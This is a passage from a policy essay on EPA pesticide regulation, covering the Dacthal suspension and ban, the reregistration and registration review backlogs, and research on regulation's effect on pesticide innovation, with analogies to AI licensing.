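The reporting requirement works best when people can see the harm soon after the spraying, as when a beekeeper finds dead hives or a worker develops a rash. But it covers only information a company already has. A company that has never run a hormone study has no hormone results to report, so EPA needs the call-in to require the study. An AI law that required developers to report dangerous incidents would have the same gap.

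### Dacthal

Dacthal controls weeds in broccoli, cabbage, onions and similar crops. Its active ingredient is dimethyl tetrachloroterephthalate, or DCPA. A single company, AMVAC, held the registrations. By 1999, EPA had signs that DCPA affected the thyroid in rats. Thyroid hormones guide brain growth before birth. In 2013 EPA issued a call-in for more than 20 studies, including one that would measure these hormones in pregnant rats and their young.

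According to EPA (2024), the thyroid study was due in January 2016. AMVAC submitted several other studies between 2013 and 2021 that the agency considered insufficient. In May 2021 the company sent a preliminary report that helped set the doses for the thyroid study, but not the study itself. On April 28, 2022, more than six years after the deadline, EPA (2022) announced a notice of intent to suspend. AMVAC submitted the thyroid study that August. The company had evidently started work before the notice, so the threat of suspension may not fully explain the submission.

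The suspension did not begin until August 22, 2023, after a hearing and almost 16 months after the notice. By then EPA had the thyroid study, and it suspended DCPA only because other studies were still missing. The notice covered the concentrated form of DCPA that goes into the finished weedkiller, so farmers could keep using the weedkiller they had. In November 2023 AMVAC supplied enough data, and EPA lifted the suspension.

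By then, EPA had concluded that Dacthal was dangerous. It had published its assessment in May 2023, nine months after receiving the thyroid study. But a suspension for missing data ends when the data arrive, even if the data show that the product should not be on sale.

#### What the study found

DCPA lowered thyroid hormones in rat fetuses at a dose of 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight a day. Their mothers showed no thyroid effects at ten times that dose. EPA estimated that people mixing, loading or spraying the product were absorbing up to 2.42 milligrams per kilogram a day, more than twice the dose that affected the fetuses.

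EPA said in its press release that some pregnant women handling Dacthal could have exposures four to 20 times greater than what it considered safe for unborn babies. The emergency order suggests that the worst cases exceeded EPA's usual limit by much more. Rat fetuses showed no effect at 0.1 milligrams, and EPA wants human exposure to be at least 100 times lower than that, because people may be more sensitive than rats and some people are more sensitive than others. The worst-case exposure of 2.42 milligrams is about 2,400 times the resulting limit of 0.001 milligrams. It is 24 times the dose that had no effect in rats, so the press release may have left out the hundredfold margin.

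EPA looked at 39 combinations of task and equipment and had concerns about 37 of them, even when workers used closed tractor cabs, respirators or other strong protection. The label told people to stay out of treated fields for 12 hours, but for most tasks the risk to people entering the fields lasted more than 30 days. For some applications, spray drift was a concern more than 300 feet from the field.

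These estimates come from rat studies and exposure models, so they do not show how many children Dacthal harmed, if any. That would be very hard to find out. Low thyroid hormone before birth can reduce a child's IQ and impair motor skills, but the damage may not be obvious in a newborn, and years later people would be unlikely to trace it to a weedkiller. Companies' reports of adverse effects would probably never have revealed this harm.

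#### From the assessment to the ban

AMVAC spent the next year proposing restrictions. It gave up a powdered version of Dacthal and asked to end the pesticide's use on turf, such as golf courses. By May 2024 it had also offered a 200-foot buffer around fields and a ban on spraying over transplanted crops. EPA concluded that these restrictions would deal with the risks to neighbors and field workers. For neighbors, it based that conclusion on a safety margin of 30, though it used 100 elsewhere in the order.

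That left the people handling the weedkiller. AMVAC proposed to limit how much each person could handle in a day, which would have raised their safety margin to 98, just short of the 100 that EPA wanted. EPA rejected the limit because nobody could enforce it. Handlers mix, load and spray the product and clean the equipment, and farms did not have to record how much each person handled. An AI developer that offered to restrict how customers use a risky model could face the same objection if the regulator had no way to check.

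EPA warned the public about Dacthal in April 2024, and AMVAC said it had stopped selling the product until EPA approved a new label. In a letter that May, the Center for Food Safety (2024), which has many farmworkers among its members and supporters, asked for an emergency suspension and objected to warnings "that put the burden on those with the least power." This was a strong argument because a pregnant worker can seldom choose which fields to enter or learn what a grower has sprayed there.

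On August 6, 2024, EPA announced the emergency suspension, its first in almost 40 years. AMVAC's promise to stop sales was not enough, because EPA could not enforce it and growers still had an unknown amount of Dacthal. The order banned growers from using the Dacthal they had and allowed them to return it to AMVAC. A government would find it much harder to recall an AI model whose weights people had already downloaded.

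EPA estimated that the ban could cut revenue by up to 20 percent for growers of bok choy, collards and kale, and it expected green onion and leek growers in California to have serious trouble with weeds. Most other growers had alternatives. Consumers would hardly notice, because these vegetables trade on a world market and prices were unlikely to rise.

EPA later announced that AMVAC had agreed to cancel its registrations voluntarily. The agreement spared both sides a long fight, and EPA has since finalized the cancellations, according to Chemical Processing's *EPA Finalizes DCPA Ban*.

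### How typical the case is

There seems to be no published figure for how long call-ins take from the notice to the reviewed study, or for how often they end in suspension. EPA described the type of notice it sent AMVAC as "very rarely used," though it issued others, including the one in May 2012 and another in January 2011. Without knowing how many studies were overdue, we can't tell whether notices were rare because companies usually submitted studies on time or because EPA usually let them be late.

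In its 1986 audit, GAO criticized EPA's follow-up on the studies it had demanded for older pesticides, but the audit also offers some evidence about correction in general. It covered special reviews, in which EPA weighs a pesticide's risks and benefits after new evidence of danger. EPA completed 32 of these reviews from 1976 to late 1985. It canceled a few of the ingredients outright, restricted nearly all the others and left only one alone. So EPA could correct its mistakes, but the reviews generally took two to six years, and the pesticides could stay on sale in the meantime.

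These figures are old, and EPA chose the pesticides because it already suspected them, so the figures are weak evidence of how often an ordinary approval turns out to be wrong.

### Who pays for the delay

The Dacthal ban came about eleven and a half years after the call-in. EPA had allowed about three years for the thyroid study, but it arrived more than six and a half years late. EPA spent the last two years on its analysis and on talks with AMVAC.

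A company in this position has a strong reason to delay the study, while workers and their children bear the risk. The best result only lets the company keep selling its product, and if the study finds a serious danger, it may lose the product. Suppose a weedkiller earns $5 million a year and there is a one-in-three chance that the study will end its sales. On average, each year of delay is then worth almost $1.7 million to the company, before counting what it saves by paying for the study later.

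Competitors can sometimes help enforce a data call-in. When several companies share the cost of a study, those that have paid have reason to complain about one that has not. AMVAC was the only seller of DCPA, so no competitor had an interest in pushing it to finish the required studies.

EPA could have changed AMVAC's calculation by sending the notice in 2016, but it had reasons to wait. Threatening a product that farmers rely on leads to complaints, and a contested hearing takes staff time. A company that has sent some of its studies can also argue that it is taking the "appropriate steps" the law requires. Since the law did not force EPA to act, the agency could put off the dispute from one year to the next.

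Congress has made some other penalties much harder to avoid. For example, AMVAC also had a special registration to sell Dacthal in Wisconsin, and EPA noted in the emergency order that this registration was about to end anyway because the company had not paid its annual fee.

An AI regulator could use a similar power to order every developer to test for a newly discovered danger, such as a way around their models' safeguards. Many of these tests take only days or weeks, so the regulator could set much shorter deadlines than EPA does, and it would have to because models go out of date quickly.

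## Reviewing products already on the market: reregistration and its successor

In 1972 Congress ordered EPA to re-examine every pesticide already on the market, and the agency did not finish deciding on the active ingredients until 2008. This program, known as reregistration, is a good test of the claim that a backlog stops the market, because at the start every pesticide on the market was in the backlog. Most older pesticides stayed on sale during the review. AMVAC, for example, kept selling Dacthal for years while EPA waited for an overdue study. Farmers kept their weedkillers and insecticides, and the public went on eating residues of chemicals that companies had not fully tested.

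### Fifty thousand products by October 1976

When Congress passed FIFRA in 1947, it mainly wanted to protect buyers from pesticides that did not work or that poisoned people quickly. Over the next 25 years scientists began to worry about slower harms, such as cancer, birth defects and damage to wildlife, and the government started asking for studies of them, mostly from companies with new pesticides or new uses. In *Reregistration and Tolerance Reassessment Remain Incomplete for Most Pesticides*, Guerrero (1989) told a Senate subcommittee on GAO's behalf that the government had no systematic way to apply the newer requirements to older products. Some older studies were also useless, because laboratories had done them badly or with methods that scientists no longer accepted.

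The 1972 law gave EPA until October 21, 1976, to bring the older products up to the new standard. GAO counted about 50,000 registered products in the 1980s. In 1975 Congress extended the deadline by a year because EPA lacked resources and had been slow to set up a program. In 1978 Congress told the agency to start with pesticides used on food and removed the deadline.

GAO's 1986 audit found that, by March 31 of that year, EPA had not completed a final reassessment of any of the roughly 600 active ingredients. It had completed preliminary reviews of 124, in which staff went through the studies on file and listed what was missing. Between a third and a half of the necessary data was missing or inadequate. Even with these gaps, the reviewers found enough cause for concern to impose new restrictions on about 60 percent of the 124 ingredients, mostly through label changes.

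Companies had little reason to respond quickly to EPA's preliminary reviews. About half of their responses were overdue, including some label changes meant to protect people. Hugh Wessinger, a GAO official, told a House subcommittee in 1987 that EPA had not issued a single cancellation notice to enforce the requirements. EPA officials told GAO that canceling a registration took too much time and labor.

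The finish date moved repeatedly:

| Year | Who set or estimated the date | Expected finish |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Congress | October 1976 |
| 1975 | Congress | October 1977 |
| 1978 | Congress | No deadline |
| 1987 | EPA, for active ingredients only | About 2024 |
| 1988 | Congress | About 1997 |
| 1993 | EPA | 2006 |

EPA made its last reregistration decisions on active ingredients in September 2008. That was about 11 years later than the 1988 law required, but 16 years earlier than the agency had expected before that law.

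### Reviewing chemicals instead of products

The most useful change Congress made in 1978 was to let EPA make one decision about an active ingredient and apply it to every product that contained it. With 50,000 products and 600 ingredients, the average ingredient was in more than 80 products. If an ingredient in weedkillers causes cancer in rats, EPA needs to establish that only once, and it can then order the same warning or lower dose for every product that contains the ingredient. EPA later combined closely related ingredients into "cases," which further reduced the number of reviews.

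Each product still needed some review of its own, and EPA asked for tests of the finished mixture for immediate dangers such as poisoning. About half of all products contained more than one active ingredient, and EPA could not fully reregister one of these until it had decided on every ingredient in it, so one difficult ingredient could delay the whole product.

Reviewing by chemical also left gaps. EPA assessed the long-term effects of each active ingredient separately and generally did not study combinations, because doing so was expensive and scientifically difficult. It also mostly did not review the other substances in a product, such as solvents. In 1987 it sorted about 1,200 of these and put 800 in a category of unknown toxicity, for which it planned no particular action. A regulator that reviewed AI models but not the applications built on them would save a similar amount of work,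 but could miss the danger that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe, in which two models are harmful only when someone uses them together.

Even with this shortcut, the work was slow. A preliminary review took about 18 months, five years of staff time and $100,000 in outside contracts. A pesticide used on food might need as many as 150 studies. The program's largest expense was having EPA staff read each old study, decide whether it was acceptable and work out what was missing. In 1987 the agency planned to finish about five final reviews a year. At that rate 600 ingredients would have taken 120 years, so even the estimate that the work would end in 2024 assumed a much faster pace.

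### Phases, fees and a new deadline

In its 1986 audit, GAO suggested three ways to speed up the program: having companies identify the gaps in their own data, setting legal deadlines for both the companies and EPA, and charging user fees to pay for more staff. Congress adopted all three in 1988. It also extended the program to ingredients first registered before November 1984, while EPA had planned to cover only those registered before January 1977.

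The law divided the work into five phases. First, EPA had to publish four lists covering all the ingredients by October 1989. Makers of an ingredient on any of the last three lists then had three months to tell EPA whether they wanted to keep it registered. Those that did had to identify missing or inadequate studies, agree to supply new ones, and pay the first part of a fee. In the third phase, which ended a year after EPA published the list, companies summarized their existing studies, pointed out any that showed harm, and paid the rest of the fee. In the fourth, EPA checked for gaps in the studies itself. In the last phase, the agency reviewed all the data and decided what to do about each product, which it expected to take three to nine years depending on the chemical.

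The early phases forced companies to commit themselves. In 1986, a company that ignored a letter from EPA usually kept its registration. After 1988, EPA could cancel a product if its maker did not reply within three months. Congress expected the fees to bring in about $160 million over nine years.

The first list was the weak point. It covered the 194 cases that EPA had already partly reviewed, including most of the major food pesticides. Companies with ingredients on this list did not have to identify the gaps themselves. Congress also let EPA set the schedule for their fees and studies, so the pesticides people were most likely to eat had the loosest timetable.

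By September 1993, five years after the law passed, EPA had reregistered 250 of 20,000 older products, according to GAO's October testimony, *Pesticides* (1993). The agency expected to finish in 2006, about nine years late. It also projected a deficit of $20 million, which GAO thought was too low because it left out some costs. The schedule for lawn pesticides had slipped by up to four years, and EPA had not yet written guidelines for assessing their effects on health.

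Reregistration was delayed partly because EPA kept rejecting companies' studies. GAO's *Pesticides* (May 1993) recommended that the agency estimate how much time the "high percentage" of rejected studies would add. Some of these studies take four years, so a company that had to repeat one might not finish until the end of the 1990s. The 1988 law had moved work from EPA to the companies, but a company's flawed studies still delayed the agency.

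GAO also suggested that Congress require EPA to finish reviewing the most important food pesticides before starting on others. EPA declined to change its timetable and said it would complete the first list by 2000.

### The deadline that EPA nearly met

Congress responded with the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, which introduced the stricter test for food residues. The law gave EPA ten years to apply this test to the 9,721 existing residue limits and exemptions, giving priority to the pesticides that seemed most dangerous. It also required the agency to publish annual goals, with a list of the chemicals it expected to decide on over the next two years.

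EPA completed more than 99 percent of these decisions by August 3, 2006, ten years after the law passed. It settled the remaining 84 limits, which covered five pesticides, in September 2007, when it finished estimating the combined risk from the N-methyl carbamates, a family of chemicals that includes several insecticides.

This is the one large deadline in the program's history that the agency came close to meeting, and several things may explain why. The published schedules made it easy for Congress to see whether EPA was putting off difficult chemicals. EPA also combined the food decisions with reregistration, so one review of a chemical could settle many limits. In 1989 there were about 15 limits for each food pesticide. By the late 1990s, companies had presumably also sent many of the studies that EPA had demanded in the previous decade. The deadline probably helped, but it would have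 been much harder to meet in 1976, when most of that evidence did not exist.

The work also depended on funding, and the 1988 fees were due to expire in 1997, before it was finished. From 2004, PRIA's annual maintenance fees on registered products helped pay for it. In the current version of the law, Congress told EPA to collect an average of $42 million a year in maintenance fees. Without adjusting for inflation, that is more than twice what Congress expected the 1988 fees to raise each year.

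### Finished ingredients, unfinished products

EPA completed its last decisions on active ingredients in September 2008. It had decided 384 of the 613 cases. The other 229, or 37 percent, dropped out because all their registrations had ended before EPA reached a decision. The dropout rate may have been higher, because in 1989 EPA had counted 822 cases and expected companies to support only about 600 of them. Some of the drop from 822 to 613 cases may come from regrouping the chemicals, though.

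A decision about an ingredient protects people only once it changes what is done in the field. If EPA decides that workers need respirators, the label of each product has to say so. After each decision, EPA therefore asked manufacturers for revised labels and data on each product. In March 2009, six months after the agency finished its ingredient decisions, more than half of the products had still not completed this step.

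| Status of older products | March 2009 | September 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Reregistered | 3,472 | 5,121 |
| Amended (products with several ingredients) | 979 | 3,491 |
| Canceled | 5,714 | 11,702 |
| Suspended | 13 | 40 |
| Still pending | 12,061 | 4,621 |
| Total | 22,239 | 24,975 |

The 2009 figures come from EPA's *Product Reregistration* (2009), which gave 2014 as the target for the last decisions. At the fiscal 2008 rate of 1,197 products a year, the remaining ones would have taken ten years. More than 4,600 were still left in September 2016, when EPA's target for conventional pesticides was 2026. EPA has since described its goal as 120 products a year. Clearing the 2016 backlog at that pace would take 38 years, so EPA expected either to go faster or that companies would abandon most of these products.

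Abandonment would fit the recent pattern. EPA completed 483 products in fiscal 2016. Of these, 404 were cancellations and only 14 were full reregistrations.

### Why companies gave up their registrations

By September 2016, 57 percent of the products on which EPA had completed action had been canceled. EPA says it usually cancels a product at this stage because the company did not pay its annual fee or asked for the cancellation. Neither reason requires the agency to find that the product is harmful, so the 57 percent figure does not by itself show that strict regulation removed thousands of dangerous pesticides.

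The maintenance fee is the same however well a product sells. Suppose a company has 20 registered versions of the same weedkiller, and three of them account for nearly all its sales. At the current rate of $4,875 a product, the other 17 cost almost $83,000 a year to keep registered. The company also has to revise the label and supply data on the mixture for each one. It will probably give most of them up, and its customers will hardly notice, because they can still buy the three best sellers.

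Companies also held registrations for products they no longer made. Before 1988 it cost little to keep one in case demand returned. In its 1987 plans, EPA expected companies to withdraw about 35 percent of the older active ingredients, partly because they had stopped producing some of them. Eventually, 37 percent of cases dropped out.

The number of products began to fall well before EPA had reviewed many of them. Guerrero put the number subject to reregistration at about 35,000 in 1989 and reported that EPA expected many cancellations because of the fees and other new requirements. By September 1993, GAO counted 20,000 older products. The two counts may not cover exactly the same products, but EPA's decisions could not account for a drop of about 15,000, since the agency had reregistered only 250.

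Some companies must have withdrawn products for safety reasons. A company that expected bad results from a cancer study could avoid paying for it by withdrawing the product. Others may have dropped safe products because the testing cost more than a small market could repay, depriving growers of minor crops of useful products. EPA's totals do not separate these cases. A flat fee is a poor way to sort safe products from dangerous ones, because a company selling a dangerous product with high sales can easily pay it.

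The effect continues. EPA canceled another group of registrations on October 15, 2025, because nobody had paid that year's fee, according to PolicyRisk.

This complicates the answer to critics of licensing. The backlog did not take products off the market, but the cost of staying in the program did, and it affected the smallest products most. An AI law with an annual fee for each registered model would probably remove neglected models quickly, but it might also discourage a university from keeping a little-used model available to other researchers.

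### The fifteen-year cycle

GAO warned in 1987 that EPA would need to update its decisions continually as science advanced to avoid another enormous catch-up effort. Congress later adopted registration review, in which EPA re-examines every pesticide at least once every 15 years. According to the National Law Review, Congress made the cycle mandatory in 2007 and gave EPA until October 1, 2022, to finish the 726 cases for pesticides registered before October 2007.

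Registration review begins with a public work plan for each ingredient, which is open for comment for at least 60 days. EPA issues a data call-in if it needs new studies, drafts a risk assessment, and proposes any new restrictions. After more comments, it makes a decision. An *interim* decision means the main assessment is complete but EPA has not finished its work on endangered species or hormone disruption. A *final* decision comes once that work is done.

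EPA missed the 2022 deadline. A few days beforehand, the agency's *Pesticide Registration Review Deadline* (2022) said that pesticides without a finished review "can remain on the market" and that people could keep using them according to the label. Congress then gave EPA four more years, until October 1, 2026. By then newer pesticides had also come due for review, which brought the total to 799 cases.

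At the end of September 2025, a year before the deadline, EPA had made interim or final decisions on 639 cases and had 160 left, many of which it described as scientifically complex. It had averaged about 35 decisions a year since 2007, so it needed to work more than four times as fast on harder cases. The count of 639 also overstated EPA's progress, because it included interim decisions and the deadline was for final ones. Censeo's process review for EPA counted more than 760 open cases in the same month. That figure is probably higher than 160 because an interim decision leaves a case open and some open cases are not due until later.

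While reviews were delayed, many pesticides stayed on sale under rules that EPA later found were not strict enough. EPA had decided 394 conventional pesticide cases and found that 357 of them, or 91 percent, needed new measures to reduce risk. None of the 151 biopesticide cases did. Most of the measures were probably label changes rather than bans, and some may have been minor. But many had not reached users even after the decision. Across all types of pesticide, EPA had put the measures fully into effect in 89 of the 392 cases that required them.

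#### Where the time goes

EPA can wait seven or eight years for companies' data, according to Censeo. Some studies arrive after EPA has finished its risk assessment, and scientists then have to redo part of it. EPA often takes a long time to decide on requests to waive a study, and if it refuses, the company starts the study years late.

The length of the process creates more work. Over seven or eight years, scientists publish new findings, and EPA may have to request more studies in response. Groups inside the office also work on the same chemical at different times, so if the group that estimates drinking water contamination finishes last, the toxicologists and economists may have to revise their work. Review by the White House budget office can add months, as can waiting for wildlife agencies with their own backlogs to consider the effect on endangered species.

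Censeo also found that EPA often gives priority to new products because the law sets shorter deadlines for them. The same scientists review old and new chemicals, so work on one takes time from the other. Even so, in fiscal 2025 EPA decided most new applications late.

### What happened in October 2026

In July 2026, CropLife America asked Congress to extend EPA's deadline in its *2026 Policy Priorities* (2026). A farm bill in the House would have extended it to 2031, but Congress did not pass the bill before October 1. The temporary funding law that kept the government open until December 11 did not extend the previous farm bill either, according to Little Apple Post's *Farm Bill expiration leaves CRP in limbo* (2026).

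EPA was still issuing decisions in the last days before the deadline. On September 28 it released its final decision on 4-CPA, a chemical that stops mung beans from growing long roots as they sprout. Aidala (2026) reported in *EPA Announces the Availability of the Final 4-CPA Registration Review Decision* that the agency had found no risks from the registered products. There seems to be no published count of how many of the 160 cases the agency finished, but it probably did not finish them all, since lawmakers are still offering it five more years.

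The offer was still pending in December. Leaders of the agriculture committees released a negotiated farm bill on December 6, and *The Farm Bill Deal Is Still a Chemical Industry Wish List* (Common Dreams, 2026), an opinion piece, complained that it put off the reviews until 2031. Congress had not passed the bill by December 8, which left the timetable for hundreds of pesticide reviews unsettled. Some lawmakers wanted to attach it to the next funding bill, and the main objections concerned food assistance, according to Cameron (2026), in *Farm bill complicates efforts to avert government shutdown*.

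No pesticide left the market because EPA missed the deadline. Under FIFRA, a product stays on sale unchanged until the agency acts against it or its registration ends for some other reason. Thirty environmental, farm and animal welfare groups made this point in an April letter to Congress, the Center for Biological Diversity's *Oppose Farm Bill Section 10204’s 5-year Extension of Pesticide Registration Review Deadlines* (2026). They accepted that EPA would need more time for most ingredients but feared that every future farm bill would add another five years. They wanted any extension to require EPA to finish reviewing at least 100 ingredients a year, beginning with those that other countries have banned. If EPA fell short, the deadline would go back to 2026.

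The last part of this plan, restoring the 2026 deadline, is weaker than it looks. It would put EPA in breach of the law again, but every pesticide would stay on sale. The pressure would have to come from lawsuits, which are also slow. In April 2026 EWG (2026), an environmental health group, asked a federal appeals court to order EPA to answer its petition about residues of the weedkiller glyphosate on oats. The group had waited seven years for an answer and blamed EPA for leaving the question to registration review.

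EPA has handled other specific concerns in the same way. It still has a few special reviews open, including those for ethylene oxide and the weedkiller atrazine, and plans to finish them through registration review. This avoids studying the same chemical twice, but means the most urgent questions go through the slowest process.

### Who gains from a backlog

A new pesticide cannot be sold until EPA approves it, but an older one can stay on the market while EPA reviews it. Backlogs therefore benefit companies that already sell pesticides by delaying both new products and protections against the risks of existing ones.

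The longer EPA takes, the greater the advantage for products already on the market. Suppose a company invents a moth spray that is safer than the one most orchards use. It cannot earn anything from the new spray until EPA approves it, while the older spray stays on sale, perhaps with a review ten years overdue. If EPA would have restricted the older spray, the delay lets it avoid both those restrictions and competition from the safer spray. EPA's fiscal 2025 decisions on reduced-risk food ingredients took about four years on average, so a long wait is realistic.

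CropLife America, which represents manufacturers, wants EPA to have more time to review existing pesticides, while its president complains about the wait for new ones. Both positions suit companies that own many older products and have newer ones in the queue. A startup whose only product is new gains nothing from the extra review time, and the backlog leaves it with nothing to sell.

Letting the old pesticides stay on the market made sense. If Congress had made every registration lapse at the 1976 deadline, or even in 1986, farmers would have lost almost everything they used, including many products that later passed. A backlog stops the whole market only if existing products lose their approval unless they receive a new decision by a fixed date. Marchand's fear of a stalled industry would be justified under such a rule.

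An AI licensing law would raise this choice as soon as it took effect. If existing models could stay on sale until the regulator reviewed them, a slow regulator would leave people with older models and mostly hurt companies trying to release better ones. The advantage to established companies might fade sooner than it does with pesticides, because AI models go out of date quickly. But a new company would still have to wait for permission while its rivals earned the money to build their next model.

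## Whether registration slowed the invention of new pesticides

The most serious objection to licensing is that review stops invention. After Congress tightened pesticide law in 1972, new active ingredients nearly stopped reaching the market, but only in 1977 and 1978. The longer-term effects are harder to measure. Economists found that the cost of EPA's required tests reduced the number of new chemical pesticides and discouraged companies from developing them for small crops. They also found that the rules pushed companies toward less harmful products.

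### How many new ingredients reached the market

EPA's *1996/1997 Pesticides Industry Sales and Usage* reports how many active ingredients the government first registered in each year from 1967 to 1997.

| Years | New active ingredients | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1967–1969 | 48 | 16.0 |
| 1970–1979 | 138 | 13.8 |
| 1980–1989 | 129 | 12.9 |
| 1990–1997 | 164 | 20.5 |

The average fell by about a fifth between the late 1960s and the 1980s, then rose to its highest level in the series.

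The averages do not show how close new registrations came to a freeze in 1977 and 1978. The government registered 35 new ingredients in 1975 but only three in 1977 and five in 1978, then 17 in 1979. During the slump, companies were adjusting to the first big increase in required testing, and EPA could not approve a new ingredient with missing studies until Congress allowed conditional registration in 1978. The timing suggests that the demand for complete evidence caused much of the slump. But the rush of approvals in 1975 may also have contributed, by including products that would otherwise have been approved later.

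The rise in the 1990s included many new ingredients that probably mattered little to most farmers. EPA classed 90 of the 164 new ingredients from 1990 to 1997 as "safer," a label that covered biological and naturally occurring pesticides as well as less hazardous chemicals. Biological pesticides had only about 2 percent of the market. The 74 ingredients not classed as safer amount to about nine a year.

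More recent figures are less complete. EPA had until October 2026 to review 65 ingredients registered after fiscal 2007, according to Messina's *Pesticide Program Dialog Committee Meeting (PPDC)* (2025). Since reviews come due 15 years after registration, those ingredients were probably registered over about four years, or roughly 16 a year. EPA's goal for fiscal 2025 was 30. By mid-June, more than eight months into the year, Messina listed five that EPA had registered and four more that it had proposed to register. Unless the list left out a lot, EPA was far behind its goal.

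The record shows a short stoppage, a moderate decline and a recovery that relied heavily on lower-risk products. It measures arrivals in the United States rather than inventions. A chemical that a company developed for farmers overseas counts as new when EPA registers it, and one that a company abandoned because the tests cost too much never appears.

### The economists' estimates

Much of the research on this question comes from Michael Ollinger and Jorge Fernandez-Cornejo, economists at the US Department of Agriculture. Their 1995 report for the department, *Regulation, Innovation, and Market Structure in the U.S. Pesticide Industry*, concluded that regulation discouraged new chemical pesticides, favored large companies over small ones and made the products less toxic. They described the data and method in a journal article three years later.

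*Innovation and Regulation in the Pesticide Industry*, by Ollinger and Fernandez-Cornejo, reports 46 new chemical pesticides from 1972 to 1976 and 30 from 1985 to 1989, a drop of about a third. It reports none in 1978. The share of the industry's research spending that went to health and environmental tests rose from 14 percent in 1970 to 47 percent in 1989.

To find out how much of the drop came from regulation, they studied the 20 largest pesticide companies from 1972 to 1991. They estimated how the number of new products a company registered in a year varied with its research spending, recent growth and market share, and with the industry's growth and the strictness of regulation. Because regulation itself forces companies to spend more on research, they replaced each company's actual research spending with a prediction based on other information.

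Nobody can measure strictness directly, so they tried three substitutes. Each gave a similar result.

| Measure of regulation | Fall in new pesticides for a 10 percent rise in the measure |
|---|---|
| EPA's estimate of what its required tests cost | 20 percent |
| Share of industry research spent on health and environmental tests | 15 percent |
| Staff of EPA's pesticide office | 16 percent |

These are large effects. The same model implies that 10 percent more research spending produces about 9 percent more new products, so a company would have to raise its research budget by more than 20 percent to offset a 10 percent rise in test costs.

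The estimates are also quite uncertain. The margin of error on the first runs from a fall of about 3 percent to more than 30 percent. EPA's testing costs nearly doubled between 1972 and the rules of 1982. The 20 percent estimate, applied to that whole increase, would predict a drop of about three-quarters in new products. The actual drop was about a third, though rising research budgets may have offset part of the effect. An earlier doctoral thesis by Upton Hatch, which the article cites, attributed a fall of only 7 to 9 percent to the longer development times of 1968 to 1982.

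#### Why the estimates do not settle the cause

The evidence is weaker than the model's 388 observations make it look. Each observation is one company in one year, but all the companies faced the same rules, so the regulation measure has only one value per year, or about 20 in total. That measure mostly rose over the period, so anything else that changed steadily in the same years, such as the difficulty of finding new chemicals, could produce the same pattern. Apart from growth in sales, the model does not account for such trends.

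When Ollinger and Fernandez-Cornejo split the period in half, they found a similar effect for 1972 to 1981 and no statistically significant one for 1982 to 1991. They concluded, plausibly, that regulation did not get much stricter in the second half, since EPA's cost estimate barely rose after 1982. If so, the study measures the effect of tightening rules and gives little indication of whether an industry keeps inventing less once it has adapted to them.

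The economists used EPA staff numbers as a measure of strictness because approval times had stayed fairly constant, which suggested to them that more staff meant closer examination. Their result therefore doesn't show that cutting staff speeds up invention. The pesticide office has lost about a third of its staff since 2005, and most of its decisions now come late.

#### Less toxic products

Ollinger and Fernandez-Cornejo found that raising testing costs by 10 percent, about $1.5 million per pesticide, increased the number of less toxic new pesticides by about 5 percent. Critics had predicted the opposite, arguing that expensive tests would push companies toward powerful, broad-acting chemicals that could earn back the cost but would do more harm. An earlier draft of the study, *Innovation and Regulation in the Pesticide Industry* (1995), estimated that it took about $29 million of industry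 testing for each pesticide whose toxicity changed. The two figures are consistent, since an extra $1.5 million on each of 20 pesticides would come to $30 million and move one of the 20 into the safer group.

This part of the study rests on only 18 yearly figures, each a four-year average that overlaps with its neighbors. The raw counts are also less impressive, since about 60 percent of new pesticides had at least one listed toxic effect in both 1972–1976 and 1985–1989. Chronic effects, such as cancer, did become less common, falling from six or seven of the 46 earlier products to one of the 30 later ones. Because the 1972 law put new emphasis on chronic harm, a drop there is better evidence that regulation was responsible than a general improvement would have been.

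Farmers probably would not have demanded this change themselves. In research that Ollinger and Fernandez-Cornejo cite, weedkiller buyers responded roughly 20 times as strongly to a product's effectiveness as to its safety for users or groundwater. AI customers may behave similarly when a danger falls mostly on other people.

Some economists argue that strict rules make an industry more inventive overall, an idea known as the Porter hypothesis. The think tank ITIF (2011) reviewed the evidence on it across several industries. The pesticide studies support a narrower version, in which regulation reduced the number of new chemicals but changed what companies looked for.

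### Fewer companies and neglected crops

Between 1972 and 1989 the number of companies doing substantial pesticide research in the United States fell from 33 to 19, while foreign companies' share of the market rose from 18 to 43 percent. Another study, *Regulation and Firm Size, Foreign-Based Company Market Presence, Merger Choice* (Ollinger and Fernandez-Cornejo, 1994), found that research and regulatory costs hurt small innovative companies more than large ones. The age of the industry and demand from farmers also affected how many companies survived.

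This supports the critics' prediction that licensing would favor big companies. A test costs about the same whether a company has one product or 50, and a large company can spread the cost of staff and laboratories over more sales. But foreign companies also gained a lot of market share in the United States, partly because they could bring in chemicals they had already developed for other countries, so regulation did not simply protect the companies that already dominated the American market.

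Fixed testing costs also matter more when the market for a product is small. Registrations of new chemical pesticides for vegetables and other minor crops fell from 62 in 1972–1976 to 15 in 1985–1989, while registrations for corn and other major crops hardly changed. *US regulation and new pesticide registrations and sales* (Ollinger, Aspelin and Shields, 1998) found that regulatory costs reduced registrations for crop uses and forced companies to concentrate on pesticides with high revenue. Fruit and vegetable growers had complained for years that EPA's rules unfairly limited their choice of pesticides (Courbois, 1998, *Determinants of Pesticide Registration for Food Crops*).

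Congress has tried to compensate through the U.S. Code, which adds a year to a company's ten years of exclusive rights over its data for every three minor uses it registers early enough. The AI equivalents of minor crops include models for languages with few speakers. A licensing law that charged every model the same fee would discourage these first.

### Other reasons for the decline

Ollinger and Fernandez-Cornejo acknowledge a rival explanation, which is that companies find the easiest inventions first, so later ones take longer and cost more even if the rules stay the same. For that reason, they did not use development time, which rose from seven years to 11 between 1970 and 1989, as a measure of regulation. *Insect Pest Control from Chemical to Biotechnological Approach*, a 2025 review, also contrasts a "Golden Age" of insecticides with a later period of harder and more expensive discovery.

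The market had also stopped growing. American use of conventional pesticides rose from 617 million pounds in 1964 to 1,144 million in 1979, according to EPA, then fell to 975 million by 1997. Companies have less reason to look for new products when farmers are buying less, so some of the fall in the 1980s probably had nothing to do with EPA. But in the Ollinger and Fernandez-Cornejo model, industry growth had no statistically significant effect.

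The effect of mergers is harder to separate from that of regulation. When two companies combine, they may close a laboratory and drop overlapping projects. But if testing costs caused some of the mergers, the lost research is partly an effect of regulation, and a study that treated mergers as an independent cause would understate that effect.

Crops engineered to survive a particular weedkiller came too late to explain the decline of the 1970s and 1980s, but they may matter more for the years since. Once farmers could spray glyphosate over a growing crop, this cheap and familiar chemical could replace several others, which left a smaller market for new ones. Farm use of glyphosate rose from 6–8 million pounds in 1987 to 34–38 million in 1997, though part of that growth came before these crops went on sale.

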